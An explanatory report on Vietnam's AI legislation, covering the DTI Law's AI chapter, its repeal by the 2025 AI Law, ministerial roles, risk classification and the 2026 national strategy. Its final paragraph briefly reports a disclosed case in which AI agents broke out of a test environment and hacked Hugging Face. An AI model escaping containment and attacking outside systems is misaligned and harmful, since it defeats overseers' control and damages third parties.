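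MOST therefore had two direct powers over AI under this chapter, drafting the strategy and running the labelling scheme. The most demanding rules needed a government decree. This approach, which Hùng had described in November, let the Assembly legislate before officials had settled the difficult questions, but a company with a high-risk system could not know its duties from the law alone.

### From the January draft to the final law

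MIC's last published draft dates from January 2025. The final law kept the basic design described in Tilleke & Gibbins' summary of that draft but differed in several important details.

| Point | January 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Digital technology that simulates human intelligence, with goals that people set | A machine-based system with some autonomy, whose goals may be explicit or implicit |
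| Exemption from "high risk" for systems that assist people | Systems that improve the results of work people have already completed | Systems that help people optimise the results of their work |
| Largest systems | Broad scope, many users, heavy use of computing in training | Many purposes, users and parameters, and a large volume of data |
| Labels | Every digital product made by AI | Only products on a ministerial list |
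| Banned uses | Manipulation, fraud, discrimination, invasion of privacy, violation of human rights, harm to others' interests | Harm to national interests, security, social order or people's rights; destroying "fine customs and traditions" |

The exemption for assistance became much wider. Software that ranks job applicants for a manager arguably helps the manager optimise a result, so its provider could have claimed it was not high-risk, even though it affects people's livelihoods. Under the January wording, the provider would have had to show that the software improved work a person had already finished.

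The ban became less specific in the last six weeks, after the merger; the April draft had still prohibited using AI for deception and discrimination. The final law kept non-discrimination as a principle in Article 41, but the chapter no longer mentioned manipulation. The April draft had also required providers to assess risks, monitor safety and set up a complaints channel. The final law replaced these duties with the general requirements in Article 43. Legislators had asked in October for more on AI's risks and ethics, but the final law covered these points in less detail than the draft before it.

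### One duty from draft to repeal

The labelling rule shows how much changed within fourteen months. Suppose a newspaper runs a licensed image generator, uses it to make a realistic picture of a flood, and publishes the picture.

The January 2025 draft, from when MIC was in charge of the bill, would have required a clear label on the picture because AI had made it, with no list or further decision needed.

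The April draft put the Minister of Science and Technology in charge. A generated picture would have needed a mark only if the minister had listed that kind of product, and the mark could have been one that only machines recognise. Both the company providing the generator and the organisation running it would have been responsible for the mark.

Article 44 of the final law kept the list and left it with the same minister, who also had to check compliance. But Article 45 imposed the labelling duty only on the provider, so the newspaper no longer had one. The duty covered only listed products and had no effect until the minister issued a list, so the opening statement of VietNamNet's *Vietnam mandates AI-generated content labels starting in 2026*, that digital products generated by AI must carry marks from 1 January 2026, is too broad. A separate duty to tell people when they were dealing directly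 with an AI system, such as a chatbot, did not depend on a list and applied from that date.

On 1 March 2026, Article 11 of the AI Law replaced these rules. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full text in English. The generator's provider must now put a machine-readable mark on every image, sound recording or video the system produces. The newspaper still has its own duties. It must tell readers that AI made the picture if they could mistake it for a real event, and it must add a clearly recognisable label if the picture recreates a real event. Films and works of art may carry the label in a way that does not spoil them.

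The minister's list no longer exists, and the power to decide what the notices and labels look like has moved from the minister to the Government. MOST remains the lead agency for AI, so it would normally prepare these rules for the Government to issue.

The change also created a gap for older systems. The AI Law gives providers and deployers of systems already operating on 1 March 2026 another twelve months to comply, or eighteen in health, education and finance. For example, a shop's chatbot running in January 2026 had to identify itself as AI under Article 44. That duty ended in March, and the shop and its provider have until 1 March 2027 to meet the new one. During the grace period, the authorities can suspend an older system only if it risks causing serious harm.

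### The repeal

Law firms' guides can give different impressions of whether the DTI Law's AI rules still apply. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) says that the AI Law replaced the DTI Law's entire general framework for AI, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) agrees. But Morrison Foerster still lists the DTI Law among the AI laws that companies in Vietnam should know, and describes it as a statute that regulates AI.

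Article 33 of the AI Law repeals all of Chapter IV of the DTI Law, the AI chapter. It also repeals the DTI Law's definition of an AI system, its policy statement on promoting AI and its ban on harmful uses. The article also repeals "Point d" of the clause on the industry database, which in the English text of the DTI Law covers digital technology zones. This is probably a translation error for "đ", which follows "d" in Vietnamese lists and is usually written as "dd" in English versions. Point "đ" covers records of high-risk systems and labelled products.

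The AI Law takes effect on 1 March 2026 under Article 34. The DTI Law's AI chapter came into force on 1 January, so it applied for 59 days. The extra time for older systems does not keep that chapter in force, because it only delays their duties under the AI Law.

The explicit repeal was important because the DTI Law has a clause giving it priority over other laws on the same subject. If the Assembly had passed a second set of AI rules without repealing the first, a company could have argued that the older, looser rules still prevailed.

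Morrison Foerster's listing is still partly right, because the rest of the DTI Law, including some provisions on AI, remains in force. Developing AI systems and building AI data centres still qualify for special investment incentives, and specialists on AI projects can still claim the income tax exemption. The AI Law also offers AI companies the highest incentives available under several laws, including the DTI Law.

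## Minister Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng and the separate AI Law

Hùng was also the minister responsible for the AI Law, which replaced the DTI Law's AI chapter. He announced it about eleven weeks after the National Assembly passed the DTI Law and presented it to the Assembly in November 2025. The Assembly passed it on 10 December, and Hùng left office four months later.

### From the army to the ministry

Hùng was born in 1962 and spent most of his career in the military. Bảo Bình's *Portrait of new Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung* traces his career from his enlistment in 1979 through a signals school in the Soviet Union to the army company that became Viettel, the military-owned telecommunications group. He joined the company in 1997, became a major general in 2012 and took over as Viettel's general director in 2014. He also has a master's degree in telecommunications from Australia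 and one in business administration from Hanoi, according to *Viettel CEO appointed information ministry leader* (Viet Tuan, 2018).

In July 2018 the Prime Minister made Hùng acting head of MIC. The Assembly confirmed him on 24 October with 95.05% approval (Ministry of Information and Communications, *Minister of Information and Communications officially named*, 2018). He had led MIC for six and a half years when the Assembly approved him as minister of the merged MOST on 18 February 2025. He had run a large technology company before he became a regulator, which may be why he usually talked about AI as something for Vietnam to build.

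### Hùng's views on AI

Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng made his fullest public statement on AI in a speech in Hanoi on 15 September 2025, which VietNamNet covered in *Vietnam set to pass AI law and updated strategy by year end*. He called AI "intellectual infrastructure" and compared it to electricity, telecommunications and the internet. He said Vietnam needed its own AI infrastructure, including a national supercomputing centre, shared open data sets and a digital assistant for every citizen.

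Hùng argued that the fastest way to develop Vietnam's AI industry was to get businesses and state agencies to use AI, because without applications there would be no market and Vietnamese AI companies would stay small. He favoured open-source technology because it let these companies build on other people's knowledge. He expected global products such as ChatGPT to operate alongside national ones, but he wanted data to stay local and specialised applications to run on Vietnam's infrastructure. He thought local companies could compete because they knew the language and culture and had the data.

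Hùng took the risks seriously, at least in words. He said AI might prove more powerful than nuclear energy, with risks just as deep. He also thought AI could help solve the problems it caused, for example by detecting ethical violations, but that humans must always make the final decision. He called his approach a philosophy of "and", which meant pursuing innovation and control together, as well as collaboration and autonomy. This philosophy gives little guidance when two aims conflict, such as when a safety check would delay a Vietnamese product.

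When Hùng discussed Resolution 57, he said that management should focus on objectives instead of methods of control and that professionals should have the power to decide, according to VietNamNet's report on his appointment. But when he presented the AI bill, he gave the state the leading role in managing, coordinating and planning AI, VietNamNet reported. The AI Law has elements of both approaches. Companies classify the risk of their own systems, but important applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure if the Prime Minister lists them.

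### Why a second law so soon

The idea of a separate AI law predated the merger. In November 2024, when deputies discussed the DTI bill in groups, Lao Động ran an article headlined *Can thiet co dao luat rieng cua Viet Nam ve AI* ("Vietnam needs its own law on AI"). Many deputies in that discussion supported an AI chapter in the DTI bill but wanted a mechanism to control the risks.

Hùng seems to have been the first official to announce the separate law. At a forum on 29 August 2025, he said Vietnam would pass it by the end of the year and was also preparing a new national strategy and an ethics code, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam to pass first artificial intelligence law and unveil national strategy*. IAPP also dates the order to draft the law to late August, so he was probably announcing a decision the leadership had just made. No public account identifies who first proposed the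 law. Formally it was the Government's bill, and the proposal to the Assembly, Chính phủ's *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 7 November. Bảo Bình reported that Hùng signed the proposal with the Prime Minister's authority.

The Government argued that AI was creating new security risks faster than lawmakers could respond. Its main example was deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of people that criminals can use for fraud and defamation. VJST's *The Law on Artificial Intelligence must ensure four key pillars* (2025) also reports Hùng's argument that the bill would take over the DTI Law's AI provisions, abolish the originals and fill the gaps. Vietnam Law Magazine's *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Assembly's chairman, Trần Thanh Mẫn, acknowledged that the DTI Law already had an AI chapter but said Vietnam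 still needed a comprehensive framework. Prestige also played a part, with Hùng calling the law "a declaration of national vision" and one of his officials saying it would put Vietnam among the first countries with a dedicated AI law.

These are reasonable arguments for a full AI law, but they applied equally in June, when the Assembly passed the DTI Law. The Government could also have filled in that law's missing details by decree. One likely reason for the change of plan is that MIC had designed the DTI bill to promote an industry, and the bill was already before the Assembly when the merged ministry opened. Starting again was perhaps easier than fitting a full system of AI regulation into it.

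The second law moved much faster. In October, *Vietnam Draft AI Law for Consultation Released* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) described the draft as "fast tracked" and urged companies to comment quickly. The final vote came 33 days after the Government's proposal.

### The bill in the Assembly

Hùng presented the bill to the full Assembly on 21 November. It had 36 articles, set four levels of risk and banned systems at the highest, "unacceptable" level. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector* gives the maximum fines as VND 2 billion (about $75,800) for organisations and VND 1 billion for individuals, or up to 2% of an organisation's previous year's revenue for serious violations. The draft also treated high-risk AI as a "source of extreme danger", so providers and operators could owe compensation even if they were not at fault, according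 to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*.

Nguyễn Thanh Hải, who chaired the Assembly's science committee, supported the bill but asked for substantial changes. VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee found the bill's boundaries with the laws on data, science and the digital technology industry unclear. The committee wanted rules for intermediaries, to prevent risks from platforms and from foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. It also wanted rules for internal testing, because a high-risk system could cause a serious cybersecurity incident even if nobody outside the company used it. Hải asked for principles for assessing AI's effects on society, including jobs.

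The committee also objected to the word "balancing" for the bill's approach to management and promotion. It preferred "harmonizing" because it did not see the two as opposing goals. But it had told the Standing Committee that strict management could slow development and loose management could leave risks uncontrolled, which seems to describe a balance between the two.

Deputies discussed the bill in groups the same day and strongly supported having a law, according to Việt Nam News' *National Assembly sets legal framework to guide responsible AI growth* (2025). The Assembly's newspaper, Đại biểu Nhân dân, reports that Nguyễn Thị Tuyết Nga, a deputy from Quảng Trị, repeated the concern about overlapping laws. The draft created a National Committee on Artificial Intelligence to direct policy across ministries, with MOST as its focal point.

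The Assembly scheduled its full debate for 27 November. According to Nam Anh (2025), in *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted*, deputies' main requests during the session concerned the AI fund, the National Committee, vulnerable groups, jobs and AI in education. The Assembly's vice-chairman, Lê Minh Hoan, told the Government to study these opinions and approach AI in the spirit of "not being afraid but not being complacent". Hùng's replies to individual deputies do not appear in the press coverage, so the changes to the bill are the best evidence of the ministry's response.

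| Issue | Draft or request, November 2025 | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A fourth risk level, banned outright | Three levels, plus a list of prohibited acts |
| Fines | Up to VND 2 billion or 2% of revenue | No amounts; the Government sets the penalties |
| Harm from high-risk AI | Providers and operators could be liable without fault | The organisation using the system pays first and may reclaim the money |
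| National Committee on AI | Included in the draft; deputies wanted clarification | Removed |
| AI fund | Deputies wanted clarification | Kept, with a rule against duplicating other state funds |
| Vulnerable groups | Deputies wanted clearer protection | A ban on exploiting them, with children, the elderly and others listed |
| Education | Deputies wanted clearer rules on AI in schooling | Basic AI content in the compulsory curriculum |
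| Jobs and society | The committee wanted principles for assessing social impact | Impact reports for some systems that state agencies operate |
| Internal testing | The committee wanted specific rules | No separate rules; high-risk systems need assessment before they enter service and after significant changes |
| Intermediaries | The committee wanted them covered | No separate category |

The ministry did more to meet the requests on education than those on jobs or internal testing. It also made the bill easier on providers. If a hospital uses a high-risk diagnostic system correctly and the system still harms a patient, the hospital must compensate the patient. It can then seek repayment from the provider or developer, subject to any agreement between them. A small clinic with a weak contract could therefore end up paying for a large company's mistake.

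Foundation models received less attention in the AI Law than the committee wanted. The law dropped the DTI Law's "large-impact" category and sets no duties specific to general-purpose models. Such a model can still count as high-risk, partly because the number of users is one of the criteria.

On 10 December the Assembly adopted the law, now with 35 articles, with 429 of the 434 deputies present voting in favour. VnExpress' *National Assembly passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as 90.7%, which is again the share of all deputies, not just those present.

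### The three levels of risk

The adopted law (English text from VGP) requires providers to classify their own systems before release. High-risk systems are those that could significantly harm life, health, rights or national interests. Providers must check that these systems meet the law's requirements before release and after significant changes, keep technical records and let humans intervene. The Prime Minister lists the high-risk systems and decides which of them need certification from an outside body. Medium-risk systems are those that could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI, so the main duty is to tell them. All other systems are low-risk, and the authorities inspect them mainly after complaints or incidents. *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, February 2026) pointed out that companies still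 needed detailed criteria for classification, thresholds for reporting incidents and procedures for assessment.

### What MOST and the Ministry of Public Security received

The AI Law makes MOST the lead agency for state management of AI, answerable to the Government. Providers must notify the ministry of every medium-risk and high-risk system, and can ask it for help if they cannot determine a system's risk level. This role is much stronger than the coordinating one it had under the 2021 strategy.

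The Ministry of Public Security's role comes from the law's implementing plan, Decision 367, which Deputy Prime Minister Nguyễn Chí Dũng signed in early 2026. The law itself does not name the ministry. *National Artificial Intelligence Development Fund to be established* (Doan, 2026) describes the plan task by task, and VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* reports a similar division of work.

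| Task | MOST | Ministry of Public Security |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | Drafts the main decrees, the list of high-risk systems and the national strategy; issues the ethics framework | Sets requirements for AI in its own field, as other ministries do |
| Portal and register of AI systems | Builds and runs both | No separate role |
| National database of data for AI | Leads on data standards, technical regulations and algorithmic models | Runs the infrastructure of the National Data Center, secures the data and integrates the source data |
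| Inspections of how the law is carried out | Leads, with the Ministry of Justice and others | Takes part as one of the other ministries |
| Development fund | Establishes it in 2026–2027 | No separate role |

The law creates two national databases with similar names. MOST runs the National Database on AI Systems, a register that helps officials monitor products. The National Database for AI, which the state keeps at the National Data Center, holds data for training and testing AI. A start-up building a Vietnamese chatbot would notify MOST of its product through the portal, but might get its training data from that centre, whose infrastructure and security belong to the Ministry of Public Security.

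This arrangement could cause friction over standards. MOST leads on standards for AI data, but the databases that other ministries connect to the national database must also meet the National Data Center's technical standards. If the two sets of standards differ, MOST cannot resolve the differences alone.

The Ministry of Public Security also has power over AI through other laws. It drafted the Cybersecurity Law that went to the same Assembly session, according to its *Minister Luong Tam Quang presents report on four draft laws* (2025). The AI Law bans training or running AI on data in ways that break cybersecurity or personal data laws, so a single violation can fall under both the AI Law and those laws. The AI Law does not cover AI used solely for defence, security or cryptography, which leaves much of the police's own AI outside MOST's authority.

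Authority over civilian AI products is fairly unified, with one lead ministry, one portal and one classification system for companies, but authority over data and security is not. Other ministries can also set safety requirements for AI in their own sectors, so a maker of medical AI may have to follow the health ministry's rules too.

The National Committee might have helped settle disputes between ministries, but the final law left it out. MOST must now rely on the Government, where it is not stronger than the Ministry of Public Security. In September 2025 the Minister of Public Security, Lương Tam Quang, sat on the Politburo, while Hùng belonged only to the larger Central Committee. In a one-party state, this difference in rank probably matters at least as much as being named "lead agency".

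The plan also set a very tight schedule. It gave MOST until February 2026, just before the law took effect on 1 March, to submit two decrees and two lists for the Prime Minister to issue. By late April, MOST had a new minister but still had not delivered some of the documents guiding the laws on AI and digital transformation.

### The handover to Vũ Hải Quân

On 8 April 2026 a newly elected Assembly voted 481 to none to approve the ministers for the 2026–2031 term, including Vũ Hải Quân at MOST. Deputies voted on the Prime Minister's whole list, so the result reveals little about their opinion of Quân. Phạm outlines his career in *Mr. Vu Hai Quan holds the position of Minister of Science and Technology*. Quân was born in 1974 and has a doctorate in information technology. He was a doctoral fellow at the University of Trento in Italy and did postdoctoral research in Leuven, Belgium. From 2009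 he headed the AI laboratory at the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City, and he later became director of the university's parent institution, a national university.

Hùng came to the ministry from a state technology company and Quân from a university laboratory. Quân had already been standing deputy minister, the most senior of the deputies, since 3 September 2025. He took that post days after Hùng announced the AI Law and was at the ministry throughout the law's passage.

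At the handover on 9 April, Hùng asked officials to judge their work by its results for people, businesses and the economy, according to Hoang (2026), in *Transfer of responsibilities for the Minister of Science and Technology*. Quân called him a "captain" who had led the ministry through the merger and the first phase of Resolution 57, and hoped he would keep advising it. Both deputy ministers from MIC, Phạm Đức Long and Bùi Hoàng Phương, attended and were still in office, so much of Hùng's team remained.

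### AI policy since April 2026

The Government approved the new national AI strategy in August 2026, about eight months later than Hùng had promised. *Gov't approves National AI Strategy* (Kim Loan, 2026) lists 2030 targets that include at least five shared national AI platforms, ten competitive Vietnamese AI brands and eight Vietnamese-language models. Vietnam aims to be among Asia's top ten countries in AI by 2045.

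Much of the strategy continues Hùng's policy. It keeps "Make in Viet Nam", his slogan for domestic technology. The goal of reaching Southeast Asia's top three in AI research and development by 2030 was already public in August 2025, and the target of AI support for all online public services by 2030 was already in MIC's action plan of May 2024. The strategy adds that AI should help officials process every administrative file.

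The strategy shifts the emphasis somewhat by calling for products, services and public administration designed around AI from the start, whereas earlier policy mostly added AI to existing ones. It also calls skilled people the "decisive foundation" and aims to attract leading experts from abroad. That focus on talent would suit a minister who used to run a university, but Hùng had also named talent as one of his four pillars. The strategy makes the head of each ministry and province personally responsible for results, so carrying it out still depends on many bodies besides MOST.

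The ministry's position on risk has changed even less. In September 2026 Việt Nam News asked the ministry about calls from the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, and about a speech on AI safety by the European Commission's president. The ministry's digital technology institute, whose director had promoted the AI bill under Hùng, replied that these messages all supported continuing to use AI's benefits while strengthening safety. It said Vietnam's AI Law and ethics framework took the same approach.

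Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked companies to slow the improvement of their models to allow time to make them safe. The institute avoided this harder part of the question and did not say whether it agreed. It stressed instead that people remain legally responsible however autonomous a system becomes, much as Hùng had said when the AI Law took effect. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works mainly after harm has occurred.

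The institute also said that one incident did not prove AI had escaped human control. It was referring to a case OpenAI disclosed in July, in which AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The institute is right that one case cannot prove this. But the incident began in a company's internal test, and the Assembly's science committee had raised that kind of risk in November 2025. The AI Law requires developers to report serious incidents during a system's operation, but it requires assessment of high-risk systems only before they enter service and when they change significantly in use, so a company could run a dangerous test before the first assessment was due.
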